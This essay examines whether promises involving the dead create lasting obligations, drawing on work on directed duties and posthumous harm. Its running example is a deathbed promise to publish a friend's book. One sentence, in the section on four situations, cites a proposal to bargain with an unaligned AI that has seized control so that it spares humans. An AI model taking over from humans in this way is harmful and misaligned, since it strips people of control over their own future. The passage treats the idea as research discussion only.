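# Whether promises by or to the dead create lasting obligations

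## What does it mean for a promise to outlast a death?

A promise is a commitment by one party, the promisor, to another, the promisee, to do something or refrain from doing it. Most promises fall due within days or months, while both parties are alive to keep them, complain about them or call them off. But some remain to be kept after someone involved has died. People promise the dying that they will raise a child or scatter ashes, borrowers die owing money, and states sign treaties that remain in force after every signatory has died. Moral philosophy and law both address whether anyone still has a duty in such cases, and to whom, and their answers can differ.

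Suppose Tom is dying and will not finish the book he is writing. His friend Mara promises him that she will publish it, and Tom, relieved, accepts. He dies, and years later Mara dies too, with the book still unpublished, leaving some money and a daughter who promised nothing. While Tom was alive, this was a promise like any other. His death raises the question of whom Mara owes, if anyone, and her death raises the question of who now has the obligation, if anyone does.

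### The parts of a promise

Mara has a duty not to injure anyone, and she never had to agree to it. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), a promise creates a duty that the promisor takes on voluntarily and owes only to the promisee. Mara had no duty to publish anything until she promised to. David Hume found it so strange that a few words could create a duty that he compared promising to transubstantiation. Philosophers still disagree about whether the duty comes from a power to bind oneself, from a social practice or from the expectations that a promise raises.

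A duty owed to a particular person is usually called a directed obligation. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help Stephanie move house. The promisor ought to help and also owes that help to Stephanie, so a promisor who stays in bed does wrong and also wrongs her. To wrong someone, in this sense, is to violate what one owes that person. Some wrongs, such as cheating on taxes, have no victim who is easy to name. Directed obligations can also exist without a promise, since an arsonist who burns down Stephanie's house wrongs her even if they have never met.

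The difference shows in how other people may respond. De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, borrows the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between indignation and resentment. If Mara had thrown the manuscript away while Tom lay in hospital, anyone who heard of it could fittingly have felt indignation, but only Tom could fittingly have resented it as an injury to himself, and the decision whether to forgive her would have been his.

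De Kenessey gives the example of a promise to send someone comments on a draft by Friday. The promise gives the promisor a reason to send them that does not depend on how much good the comments will do. A stronger reason can outweigh it, for example if the promisor's child has to go to hospital on Friday. But the promisor still owes an explanation and some attempt to make up for the failure, such as sending extra-thorough comments as soon as possible.

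The promisee has powers too, including the power to refuse. Stephen Darwall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can give to a person who will not take it. If Tom had told Mara to leave the book alone, her words would have created no duty. Many theories of promising also require what philosophers call uptake, which may mean that the promisee knows of the promise, welcomes it, or relies on it.

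The promisee can also release the promisor. In de Kenessey's example, if the writer of the draft calls to say that a new version is coming next week and nobody need read this one, the duty to read it ends. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart therefore described the promisee as having temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter. Thomas Hobbes had earlier argued that nobody can have an obligation to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release".

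### What the promisee's death changes

This section assumes that there is no afterlife. Once Tom is dead, he does not know what becomes of his book, and nothing Mara does can please or distress him. The puzzle would be much smaller if there were an afterlife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that it may seem unproblematic to credit dead people with rights if they still exist and events in this world can affect them. But those beliefs are at least as controversial as their denial, and an argument that depended on them would persuade only people who already held them.

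On this assumption, death removes much of the structure. Tom can no longer demand that Mara get to work, hear her explanation, resent her or forgive her. He also can't release her, which is perhaps the oddest consequence. Suppose Mara rereads the manuscript and finds it bad, or publishing it would now be a far greater burden than either of them expected. If Tom were alive, he might release her. Now nobody can, unless the power passed to his heirs. If it didn't, either Mara has a duty that no one can cancel, or her duty ended when Tom died.

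None of this shows that Mara no longer has a reason to publish. A reason to act differs from a person's standing to complain, and de Kenessey argues that philosophers have conflated the two under the term "directed obligation." Tom's death could end his part in the relationship without removing Mara's reason to publish.

But a reason of that sort still seems to require someone to whom the duty is owed. Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, calls this the problem of the subject and describes two ways critics explain away the sense of obligation that many bereaved people have. Some critics say the feeling is mistaken and Mara owes nothing to anybody. Others say she does have a duty, but owes it to herself or her community, for example, rather than to Tom. Anyone who holds that she owes it to Tom has to specify which Tom they mean. The usual answer is the antemortem person, meaning Tom as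 he was while alive, and much then depends on whether events after a death can harm the person who lived before it.

On the surviving duties position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Mara can still have a duty to keep her promise even if nobody now holds a right to have it kept. Some rights concern the future, and Tom acquired one when he accepted her promise. He holds no rights now, but the reasons that gave him one, including everybody's interest in being able to trust promises, may still apply to Mara.

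### Four situations

After Tom's death, Mara is in the most familiar position, in which the promisor is alive and the promisee is dead. The promise need not have been solemn, and the promisee need not have been ill. In *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Ott (2012) discusses a case in which Susie promises Jane, who may be in perfect health at the time, to read a poem at Jane's funeral. The case is hard because Susie cannot keep her word until Jane is dead.

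If Mara instead dies first, in an accident, while Tom is still alive and waiting for his book, he can still complain or say that the promise no longer matters, but the person who made it is gone. Tom may look to her successor, meaning whoever takes over a dead promisor's property, office or institution. Here that is her daughter, who has Mara's money but did not make the promise. The duty might pass with the money or with the family tie, or it might end. The answer could also depend on what was promised. Anyone with the money can repay a loan, but Tom may have wanted Mara's judgment about his commas and nobody else's.

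When both Tom and Mara are dead, a duty to publish would have to survive Tom's death and then find a new holder after Mara's. The idea of surviving duties does not supply that holder, because such a duty binds only if an appropriate person exists to bear it. Pledges to AIs raise the same problem, since the payment may fall due long after the pledgers are dead. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a simulation pledge, under which a civilization that has spread through space would simulate AI takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare humans. However, Matolcsi's own offer of resources holds only for a future that Matolcsi lives to see.

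There may also have been no promise. Tom might have written in his will that he hoped the book would appear, without asking anyone to make sure it did. A testamentary wish is what a person wants done after death, whether or not it is written in a will. Ott's example is Mrs White, who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat. After her death, her son Jimmy wonders whether he may sell it. He never promised to keep it open, so if he owes her anything, the obligation must come from her wish, her interest in the business, or his being her son. Mara's daughter's case falls between Jimmy's and Mara's. She made no promise, but her mother did, and her inheritance is a little larger because her mother never spent the money on printing.

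### Deathbed and graveside promises

Mara made Tom a deathbed promise, which is a promise to a dying person to do something after the death. Tom heard it and could have turned it down, so it began as an ordinary promise and became puzzling only later. If Mara had said nothing in the hospital and given her word at the headstone a month later, she would have made a graveside promise, which is addressed to someone already dead. The dead person never accepts a graveside promise, although people treat the two kinds much alike and the bereaved may feel as strongly about either. If a promise needs acceptance, Mara at the headstone would have formed a resolution, perhaps a very serious one, without creating any duty to Tom.

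Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, resists that conclusion. Albrecht starts from theories on which a promise needs the promisee's consent, and extends them to cases in which someone else can supply it. A parent who promises a small child a good education accepts the promise on the child's behalf, much as the parent might accept money for the child. On Albrecht's account, people can make promises to absent promisees when they are responsible for those promisees' moral and personal development. A father at his child's grave might well meet that condition. It is less clear that Mara would meet it at Tom's grave, since friends are not usually responsible for each other in that way, and the same doubt applies to a grown child at a parent's grave.

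### Duty, performance and enforcement

Someone who asks whether Mara's promise still holds may want to know whether she has a duty to publish the book, whether she will publish it, or whether anyone can make her. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one doesn't settle the others. Mara may ignore a duty to publish, and her daughter may publish the book without having any duty to, because she likes it or thinks it will sell. A court might order Mara's estate to pay the printer under a signed contract without deciding whether anyone has a moral duty to a dead man.

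In a stock philosophical example, two people are alone on a desert island, one makes the other a promise, and the promisee dies. If nobody else ever learns of the promise, nobody can enforce it, and breaking it will not harm the survivor's reputation. If the survivor still ought to keep it, the duty cannot consist in pressure from other people.

Evidence on one of these points therefore does little to settle the others. A long record of kept promises shows that people keep them, perhaps out of affection, pride or fear of gossip, but not whether they owed it to the dead to do so. Likewise, even a perfect proof that Mara had a duty would have done little to reassure Tom unless he also knew what sort of person she was.

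Louisiana law recognizes some moral duties that no court will enforce. These are natural obligations, which arise under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Moral duties that may give rise to a natural obligation* (1984) where the law implies a particular moral duty to perform. Under the next article, *Effects of a natural obligation* (1984), a person who has freely performed such a duty cannot reclaim what he handed over. One of the Code's *Examples of circumstances giving rise to a natural obligation* (1984) is the duty of heirs to carry out gifts by the deceased that are void because he did not make them in the form the law requires. Suppose Tom left Mara a thousand dollars in a typed, unsigned note. His heirs could ignore the note, and Mara would have no remedy in court. If they chose to pay her, they could not later reclaim the money on the ground that they had never been obliged to pay.

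## Can anything that happens after death harm a person?

Breaking a promise to a living friend is usually wrong because it leaves the friend worse off. Thomas Nagel thought the same explanation covered the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) quotes his remark that breaking a deathbed promise is "an injury to the dead man". If Nagel was right, posthumous harm exists, meaning that events after a person's death can be bad for that person. Mara's promise to Tom would then need no special theory. Leaving his book in a drawer would be wrong for much the same reason that losing the manuscript while he was in hospital would have been.

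This question matters more to anyone who believes that the only way to wrong people is to harm them. Heathwood (2026) points out in *Posthumous Harm* that, on this principle, nobody can wrong the dead unless posthumous harm is possible. Some philosophers argue that it must be possible because Mara plainly has a reason to keep her word, and the best explanation is that breaking it would harm Tom. But her reason could have other explanations, such as Tom's rights or the promise itself. And someone who finds posthumous harm absurd may conclude that Mara never had the reason. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked directly, say that nothing can harm them once they are dead. The case for posthumous harm therefore needs support from something other than promises.

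Whether Tom's death was bad for him is a separate question. It may have deprived him of twenty good years even if nothing that happens afterwards can harm him, and Belshaw, in *Posthumous harms* (2009), finds it surprising that so many philosophers treat the two questions as one. The word "harm" can also mislead. Fred Feldman suspected that only an existing person can suffer a harm, but thought that an event might still be bad for someone who no longer exists. Readers who share his suspicion can substitute "bad for" throughout, which changes very little.

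### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of what is ultimately good or bad for a person into three groups. According to hedonism, only pleasant and painful experiences matter. Tom will have no more experiences, so on this view Mara's neglect can't be bad for him.

According to desire theories, it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to, whether or not they find out. Tom wanted his book published. If it never appears, he didn't get what he wanted, and it makes no obvious difference that he died before the outcome was known.

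Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of their attitudes. Heathwood supposes that false belief is on the list of bad things, and that Christopher Walken dies this year convinced that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life contained one more false belief, which is one more bad thing. Tom died believing that Mara would publish his book, so if false belief is on the list, her failure to publish it would be slightly bad for him for that reason alone.

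Opinions about whether the dead can be harmed help to shape theories of well-being, so we can't easily choose a theory first and then derive the answer from it. Ben Bramble defends hedonism partly because it excludes posthumous harm. Mark Overvold, a desire theorist, found it hard to see how anything after a person's death could serve that person's interests, so he counted only desires for things that cannot happen at a time unless the person exists at that time. Tom's desire fails this test, because a book can be published when its author no longer exists.

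### The argument from unfelt harm

Aristotle reported a popular belief that a dead man can have good and bad fortune in the same way as a living man who doesn't know what is going on. Heathwood regards the modern version of this thought as the most important argument for posthumous harm:

1. Something can be bad for a person without affecting that person's experience at all.
2. If that is possible, then something that happens after a person has died can also be bad for that person.
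3. So posthumous harm is possible.

Nagel supplied the best-known case for step 1. A man's friends betray him, laugh at him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. He never finds out and never suffers from it. Most people would still call him unfortunate. Robert Nozick's experience machine supports the same step. The machine could give someone floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel, but many people think they would be better off really writing one, even though they couldn't tell the difference.

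Anyone who rejects step 1 accepts the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. The principle has some appeal, because it is natural to wonder how something could benefit a person it never reaches. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. On the narrow version, an event is bad for a person only if the person experiences it as bad, so death is bad for nobody. On the wide version, the event need only alter the person's experience in some way, which death does by ending it. Neither Mara's neglect nor the undiscovered betrayal of Nagel's man meets either condition, so anyone who uses either version to show that Tom suffers no harm must say the same about Nagel's man. Ernest Partridge accepted that consequence, and Heathwood names several others who defend the requirement.

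Step 2 faces an older objection. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The same reasoning applies to whatever follows death. It rests on the existence requirement, which holds that something can be bad for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. The requirement still allows the cause of a harm to occur when the person doesn't exist. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later. The dumping can harm Jules because Jules exists by the time the illness comes. Nagel's man is no counterexample either, since he is alive throughout. One can therefore consistently believe in unfelt harm and deny posthumous harm.

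McMahan challenges that combination with an example. While a man is on holiday on a remote island, his life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the collapse could be a terrible misfortune for him, though he never heard of it, but no misfortune at all if it had happened just after he died. A critic can stay consistent by denying that even Friday's collapse was bad for him. But that denial depends on the narrow experience requirement, which also implies that the man with treacherous friends was not harmed.

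### The account of Pitcher and Feinberg

The standard reply to Epicurus is that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as they were before death. George Pitcher gave this reply in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), which Hauskeller (2017) summarizes and criticizes in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*. For Pitcher, an event harms people when it goes against one of their more important desires or interests. Living people have such desires about what will happen after they die, so events after their death can go against those desires.

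Pitcher's example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose William had an inherited condition that made an early death certain. Because Berkeley loved him, having a son who was going to die young would have been a misfortune for Berkeley, even if he had known nothing about it. If Berkeley had died first, it would still have been true throughout his last years that his son was going to die young. On Pitcher's account, Mara's neglect would harm Tom in the same way, by making it true that he spent his last years working on a book that nobody would publish.

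Joel Feinberg came to this view after first arguing, in the 1970s, that the true victims of harm are interests themselves. On that account, Tom's interest in his book could outlive him and be harmed after his death. By 1984 Feinberg thought this bizarre, "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". An interest has no welfare of its own, and what happens to Tom's interest matters only because it was his. Feinberg now held that the victim is the antemortem person, and he dated the harm from the moment that person acquires the interest that later events will defeat.

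Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states the principle behind such accounts. An event harms a person if it makes false something the person wants to be true. In an example from David Boonin, Alice wants her ashes scattered on her favourite mountain, but her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. The principle allows for other kinds of harm, so a person can accept it without thinking that well-being consists only of satisfied desires.

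This account does need some limits. Ott objects that on Pitcher's definition nobody could grade students fairly, or break up with anyone, without harming them. A defender can accept this, since a deserved failing grade may well be bad for a student even though the teacher has done nothing wrong. Derek Parfit raised a harder case, in which he meets a stranger with a disease that is probably fatal, strongly hopes for a cure, and never sees the stranger again. If the stranger later recovers, Parfit's life does not seem to have gone any better. Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. *The Vulnerability of the Dead* (Scarre, 2013) describes how critics have used this restriction to argue against posthumous harm. A woman may devote herself to saving Venice, but it sounds far-fetched to say that she gains from its survival centuries after her death.

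Tom has a stronger claim to have been harmed than the admirer of Venice, because he wrote the book himself and tried to get it published by asking Mara. Heathwood mentions that we might count only the frustration of a person's aims as harm, which would exclude Parfit's hopes for the stranger but include Tom's hopes for his book.

Even so, intuitions about particular lives vary, as two of Scarre's examples show. If King Priam had died while the Greek fleet was still at sea, satisfied with his city and his children, it would still seem bad for him that everything he had built was about to fall. But when a painter, Vin Gough, longs for recognition, dies miserable in a garret and becomes famous later, his fame seems to do him no good. Scarre's explanation is that we judge Priam by how long his achievements lasted and the painter by how wretched he felt. If the painter had cared little for contemporary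 applause and worked for posterity, later admiration would have been good for him. On this reasoning, how much Tom stands to lose depends on how far his purpose in writing was to be read.

### When would the harm happen?

The existence requirement has not gone away, because the harm still needs a date. Heathwood sets out the resulting dilemma, which runs as follows for Tom:

1. If Mara's neglect harms Tom, it harms him either after his death or before it.
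2. It doesn't harm him after his death, because he no longer exists.
3. It doesn't harm him before his death, because a later event would then have to cause an earlier one.
4. So Mara's neglect doesn't harm Tom.

Some philosophers reject step 2 by proposing a subject that exists after Tom's death. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that always exists, though not materially, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. Even if such things exist, it is unclear how Tom could become one, or how something without consciousness could fare well or badly. Frugé later preferred a simpler approach, which was to drop the existence requirement. Frugé (2022) argues in *Value After Death* that some of our central moral practices make sense only if people can have well-being after they die.

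But dating the harm to the event has odd results for living people too. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in the 2018 World Series, which they lost, and wishes they had won. If an unmet desire harms a person at the time of the desired event, Fabienne suffered a harm in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

Others reject step 1 and hold that the harm has no date. Nagel wrote that a person has a definite place in time but that the person's goods and ills need not. A headache, though, is bad while it hurts, and the ridicule of a living person also seems bad for the victim when it happens. Only harms to the dead would then be undated, which Heathwood finds suspiciously convenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better-motivated version of the view for death itself. Sam's death is bad for him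 if his whole life contains less good than it would have if he had not died then, and we can compare whole lives without dating the harm. But death takes away years in which Sam would have enjoyed things. Leaving Tom's book unpublished takes no enjoyment out of Tom's life, so the comparison shows a loss only if an unmet desire is already bad in itself.

Most defenders therefore reject step 3. They say that Tom suffers the harm while he is alive and wants the book published. This meets the existence requirement, because nobody can want something without existing. But Steven Luper, who defends posthumous harm, concedes that people don't usually think they have got what they wanted until it happens.

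### The charge of backward causation

Pitcher anticipated the objection that his account lets the present alter the past. Writing while Ronald Reagan was in office, he observed that if the world were blown to pieces during the next presidency, that would make it true during Reagan's term that he was the penultimate president. The explosion would not change anything that happened during that term. In Heathwood's smaller example, Mia announces that she is smoking her last cigarette, then smokes another five years later. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one wasn't her last, without having any effect on the past.

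Hauskeller objects that if it is already true that Reagan is the penultimate president, then no third president is possible and the future is fixed. But a statement can be true without being necessary. "Mara will never publish the book" may be true although she could publish it tomorrow. Heathwood adds that people who think such statements are not yet true or false can say that Tom's desire becomes frustrated only when the time for fulfilling it has passed. That position may have problems, but it doesn't require backward causation. Jenkins (2011), in *Dead and Gone*, argues instead that later events only reveal whether the person had already succeeded or failed in life. This avoids changing the past, but it is strange to say that Mara's decision about whether to burn the manuscript would only reveal something already settled.

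Joan Callahan raised a different difficulty, using the example of a negligent mortician who buries a man who asked for cremation. If the harm took place while the man was alive, the mortician seems to have been to blame before doing anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that the blame can begin with the act even if the harm is earlier. That reply seems sufficient, since blame and harm need not begin at the same time.

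James Stacey Taylor argues the causal point most forcefully. *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (Olick, 2013), a review of Taylor's book of the same name, explains his argument. Taylor accepts that some descriptions apply to people retroactively. For example, proof that emerges after a man's death may entitle us to call him a murderer. But Taylor argues that being worse off is a causal matter, and that a later event cannot bring it about. If so, being the penultimate president is a poor model for being harmed.

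Heathwood answers the charge of backward causation in two steps. First, everyone can agree that burying a man who wanted cremation makes his earlier desire a frustrated one. Second, Heathwood holds that anyone with a frustrated desire is worse off for having it, at the time of having it. It follows that the man was harmed while he had the desire, without any further influence across time. This meets the charge, but Taylor has no reason to accept the second step. Taylor is a hedonist about well-being, and for a hedonist a frustrated desire that never affects a person's experience is not bad for that person. The two disagree, once again, about whether there can be unfelt harm.

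Hauskeller also worries that no life would ever be complete. Suppose someone destroys a philosopher's masterpiece after his death, a secret copy makes him famous two hundred years later, and eight centuries after that everyone has forgotten him. Was his life bad, then good, then bad again? A defender can answer that only our knowledge changed. Kultgen's objection in *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022) is harder to answer. Kultgen argues that small posthumous harms could add up over a long enough period until a person who had lived extremely well counted as having had a life not worth living, and concludes that we should give up the idea of posthumous harm. Scarre's remarks about Priam suggest one way to limit the total. Priam probably cared less about Troy's fate a century after his death than about its fate the following year, so a later fall would have been less bad for him. But this limit would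 not apply to a poet who wants above all to have readers in two thousand years.

### Desires that nobody has any more

Desires that a person no longer has are a bigger problem for the desire account than backward causation is. Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son wanting to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster, but losing that desire by the time he is fifty. Nobody planning the birthday for the son's benefit would consider what he wanted at six, and it is hard to believe that he loses anything by not going on the ride.

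Brandt wasn't thinking about the dead, but like the boy, they no longer have their desires about what happens after their death when the time comes to fulfil them. If the boy's old desire gives him no stake in the roller coaster, Tom's desire may give him no stake in the book. Heathwood examines four responses to this argument.

One option is to count a desire only if the person still has it when its time comes. This fully explains the roller coaster case, but it means Tom's desire doesn't count, because he wants nothing by the time Mara could publish. Partridge argued along these lines that an event can harm people by defeating a desire only while they still care about the outcome. Defenders of posthumous harm can't accept this without giving up their position.

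Parfit's distinction between two sorts of desire looks more promising. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening usually wants to go only if they still feel like it then. If they don't, staying in frustrates no desire. The boy's wish was probably conditional in this way, but Tom's was not, because he knew he would be dead when the book came out and wanted it published anyway.

But suppose the boy had insisted that he wanted the ride even if he hated the idea by the time he was fifty. Then his desire was as unconditional as Tom's, and the account implies that staying at home does him some harm. His present dislike of roller coasters may outweigh that harm, but Heathwood finds it implausible that he is harmed at all.

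Boonin accepts the implication and tries to make it easier to believe. His example is Chris, who wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday but has come to prefer easy listening. If Chris's friends play easy listening, the rest of his life goes better. But his life as a whole contains one more unmet desire, and if that desire was unconditional, Boonin sees nothing strange in saying that his life as a whole is harmed. Events after death could then harm a person's life as a whole in the same way.

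Asker replies with the case of Alex, who wanted Maya Angelou's poem *Still I Rise* read at his funeral but, after careful thought, changed his mind and chose her *On Aging*. Neither desire was conditional on his continuing to have it. The family reads *On Aging*. Boonin's distinction doesn't help here, because Alex has no remaining life for the reading to improve. If the two desires were otherwise equal, the original principle implies that the reading harms Alex as much as it benefits him. The family could then just as well have read the poem he rejected, which seems wrong.

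The case suggests a third response, that an old desire stops mattering if the person has changed their mind. Brandt's son changed his, while Tom died still wanting his book to appear. Asker compares such a change of mind to releasing someone from a promise, and dying is neither a change of mind nor a release. Parfit himself held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and some readers have inferred that it doesn't matter whether dead people's desires are fulfilled. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead* (2005), argues that this inference depends on an equivocation.

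In Heathwood's counterexample, the son lost his desire because he hit his head. He never reconsidered anything, yet it still seems fine to ignore the roller coaster on his birthday. Asker's case supports the opposite conclusion. Andy is like Alex, except that he chose a poem for his eightieth birthday, and a few days before the party a stroke left him unable to have desires about poetry. His family should surely read the poem he last chose.

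Both men lost a desire through injury, but only Andy's seems to count. The reason may be that the son still has preferences about how to spend the day, and these replace what he wanted at six, while Andy has no later preference about poems. Tom has no later preference about anything, so he is closer to Andy, and on this explanation the roller coaster case doesn't threaten his claim. A critic can still reply that Andy's family should honour his choice out of respect for him, and that this doesn't show that reading the poems is good for him.

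Douglas Portmore objects that a rule about changed minds gives arbitrary results. Someone who kept switching between two poems until death would be harmed or not depending on which one they favoured when they died. And if a person works towards something for decades and then drops it in a sudden infatuation, the rule gives those decades no weight. Asker answers that the principle was meant to identify some harms, not to exclude others, and that it can be limited to stable, long-standing desires. This reply is enough to show that posthumous harm exists if the principle is sound, but it would give Mara little help if Tom had wavered about publishing.

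The last response appeals to our attitude to time. Parfit imagined a hospital patient who learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of equally painful surgery tomorrow. He will remember neither. It seems reasonable for him to hope that he had the ten hours yesterday, although that means far more pain in his life. His past suffering no longer seems to matter to him. Perhaps, then, skipping the roller coaster does harm Brandt's son, but the harm is to him at six, and at fifty he can reasonably ignore it.

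This handles the roller coaster without giving up posthumous harm, but then the harm can't explain why Mara should keep her promise. If her neglect harms Tom, the harm lies in the years when he was alive and wanted to see the book published, and those years are over. If past harms have no bearing on what anyone should do now, Mara can admit that leaving the book in a drawer harms Tom and still have no more reason to publish it than if it didn't.

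Heathwood mentions several ways to resist this argument. Parfit's patient is thinking about his own pain, and it isn't clear that his friends should share his preference. An unmet desire may also differ from pain in this respect, or past harms may matter less than future ones but still matter. Each of these responses restores a reason for Mara to publish, but may also give whoever plans the son's birthday a reason to consider the roller coaster. A very slight reason, easily outweighed by the son's present wishes, seems easier to accept than a harm that nobody has any reason to prevent.

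### Harm that doesn't depend on desire

Brandt's case does not apply to an account that leaves desires out. The usual case against posthumous harm is that harm lowers a person's welfare and nobody exists after death. Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, argues that this case also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing after the end of a life can lower the welfare of the person who lived it. Levenbook rejects that premise.

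According to Heathwood, Levenbook holds that being degraded is bad for people in itself. Sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades her and is bad for her, even though she feels nothing. Levenbook argues that sexual abuse of a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is, whether or not that person ever had a desire about it.

The timing problem is harder on this account. Someone who explains harm by desires can date the harm to when the person had the desire. Degradation would naturally count as bad when it takes place, but by then the victim is dead. Levenbook deliberately leaves timing aside. Peter Railton expressed a more general doubt about objective goods and bads. He held that what is good for people must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and informed. Similarly, something the victim would never have minded seems too remote from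 them to be bad for them.

In a passage that Scarre quotes, Belshaw, by contrast, holds that a person is harmed only if their "internal condition" is worse than it was or than it would otherwise have been. The dead have no internal condition, so on this view they can't be harmed. Belshaw asks the reader to imagine spending years on a book that fails completely after one's death, when it might have done very well. The author's experience is the same either way. Tom is in very nearly the same situation. Belshaw's view is appealing because it needs no theory of when the harm occurs. But secret betrayal doesn't change a living person's internal condition either, so the view also implies that Nagel's man isn't harmed.

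Scarre complains that Belshaw assumes a theory of well-being that the other side rejects. The complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides, since Priam's case will convince only people who already think that the fate of a man's achievements matters to how well his life went.

Taylor tries to keep some of what people ordinarily mean by harming the dead. In Taylor's terms, something is a harm *to* people when it makes their experience worse, and a harm *for* them when it defeats their interests. Mara's neglect would be a harm *for* Tom but not a harm *to* him. This distinction matters to the argument about promises, although Olick wonders whether it makes any real difference. A harm *for* Tom doesn't change his well-being, so it can't supply the ordinary explanation of why breaking a promise is bad for the promisee. Taylor also denies that anyone can wrong the dead.

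### What this means for Tom's book

Suppose Mara burns the manuscript the day after the funeral and nobody ever finds out. Hedonists and Belshaw would say she has not harmed Tom. Overvold's desire theory implies the same, as does the view that desires count only while people have them. Pitcher and Feinberg would say Tom was worse off the whole time he hoped for publication, provided he never gave up the hope and it mattered to him. If they are right, Mara's reason not to burn the manuscript depends on whether she may disregard past harms.

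On an objective list theory, the answer depends on what the list counts as bad. If false belief is bad, Tom was a little worse off for trusting her. If the relevant item is degradation, quietly burning the manuscript may not harm him, but publishing it with a mocking preface might.

Even if Mara harms Tom, the harm has little to do with her promise. Tom wanted the book published before he asked Mara for anything. If lightning had burned the manuscript, his desire would have been just as frustrated, although nobody would have broken a promise. The same would be true if he had only stated the wish in his will and Mara had promised nothing. If she had promised him something he hardly cared about, she could have broken her word without noticeably harming him. The desire account can give anyone who has the manuscript, even a stranger, a reason to preserve it, but it doesn't explain why Mara in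 particular owes it to Tom to see the book published.

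## Is a broken deathbed promise a wrong to the dead person?

If Mara burns the manuscript, she defeats Tom's hopes just as lightning would if it destroyed the pages, but she also breaks her word to him. That may be enough to make the burning a posthumous wrong, meaning a failure to do what one owes a dead person, whether or not it also harms them. In *Promises to the Dead*, Taylor (2021) observes that lay people often think deathbed promises are especially binding, and that philosophers often treat it as self-evident that breaking one is wrong. Taylor thinks they are mistaken.

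So does Ott, who sees no good answer to the question of whom Mara would owe. Ott reasons that where people have duties to one another they can also harm or benefit one another, and that there is no harm without someone who is harmed. Some duties have no particular recipient, and Ott accepts one such duty, to flush a public toilet for whoever comes in next. But Mara supposedly owes the book to Tom, who no longer exists. Anyone who thinks she owes it to him has to explain what part he plays in the duty, and must also either show that she can harm him or deny that the duty depends on harm.

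Jeremy Wisnewski tried to show that views like Ott's have absurd consequences. In his example, Susie promises Jane that she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. If nobody has duties to the dead, Susie may sleep in that morning, knowing that Jane can't mind. Ott accepts this, and compares Susie to someone who promises Ahmed to mow the lawn at his house, 32 Cherry Drive, while he spends the summer in Hawaii. If Ahmed sells the house in June, the person can stop mowing because Ahmed no longer has any interest in that lawn. Susie is likewise free to stay home because Jane no longer has an interest in anything.

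The comparison is weaker than it looks. Ahmed and his friend presumably assumed that the promise covered the lawn only while Ahmed owned it, so by its own terms the promise ends with the sale. But Susie and Jane can't have assumed that the poem was due only while Jane was alive. If Jane's death cancelled the promise, there would never be a time when Susie had to keep it, and the same would be true of every promise made to someone about their own funeral. A promise also doesn't usually lapse just because keeping it wouldn't benefit the promisee. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) describes a driver who has promised a friend a lift home and then learns that the friend is unfit and would benefit from the walk. The friend can still insist on the lift.

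Ott is more persuasive about which promises make good tests. If Susie had promised to look after Jane's children, she would have some duty to the children whatever she had said to their mother. Our sense that she must keep such a promise is therefore weak evidence that she owes it to Jane. Tom's book is a better test, provided no reader or relative is waiting for it.

### Assurance and reliance

T. M. Scanlon traces the duty to keep a promise to people's interest in being assured of what others will do. Mara's promise meets the conditions of his Principle F, which Owens quotes in full. She deliberately leads Tom to expect that she will publish the book unless he agrees that she needn't. She knows he wants this assurance, speaks in order to give it, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. Tom knows that she has these aims and beliefs, she means him to know it, and each knows what the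 other knows. Under the principle, she must publish the book unless Tom consents to her not doing so or she has a special justification.

Mara met all these conditions in the hospital. The principle does not require Tom to be alive when the time comes to publish, and he never consented to her leaving the book unpublished. Read literally, then, the principle gives her a duty that continues after his death.

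It is less clear that the reasons behind the principle still apply after Tom's death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon derives promissory duties from a more basic duty not to manipulate people unfairly. If Mara never meant to publish the book, she manipulated Tom while he was alive, and it is clear how she wronged him. But suppose she meant what she said and changed her mind a year later. Scanlon thinks a breach can wrong promisees even if all they lose is a correct expectation, but Tom no longer has any expectations to disappoint. This is why the Encyclopedia lists deathbed promises among the traditional difficulties for theories of this type.

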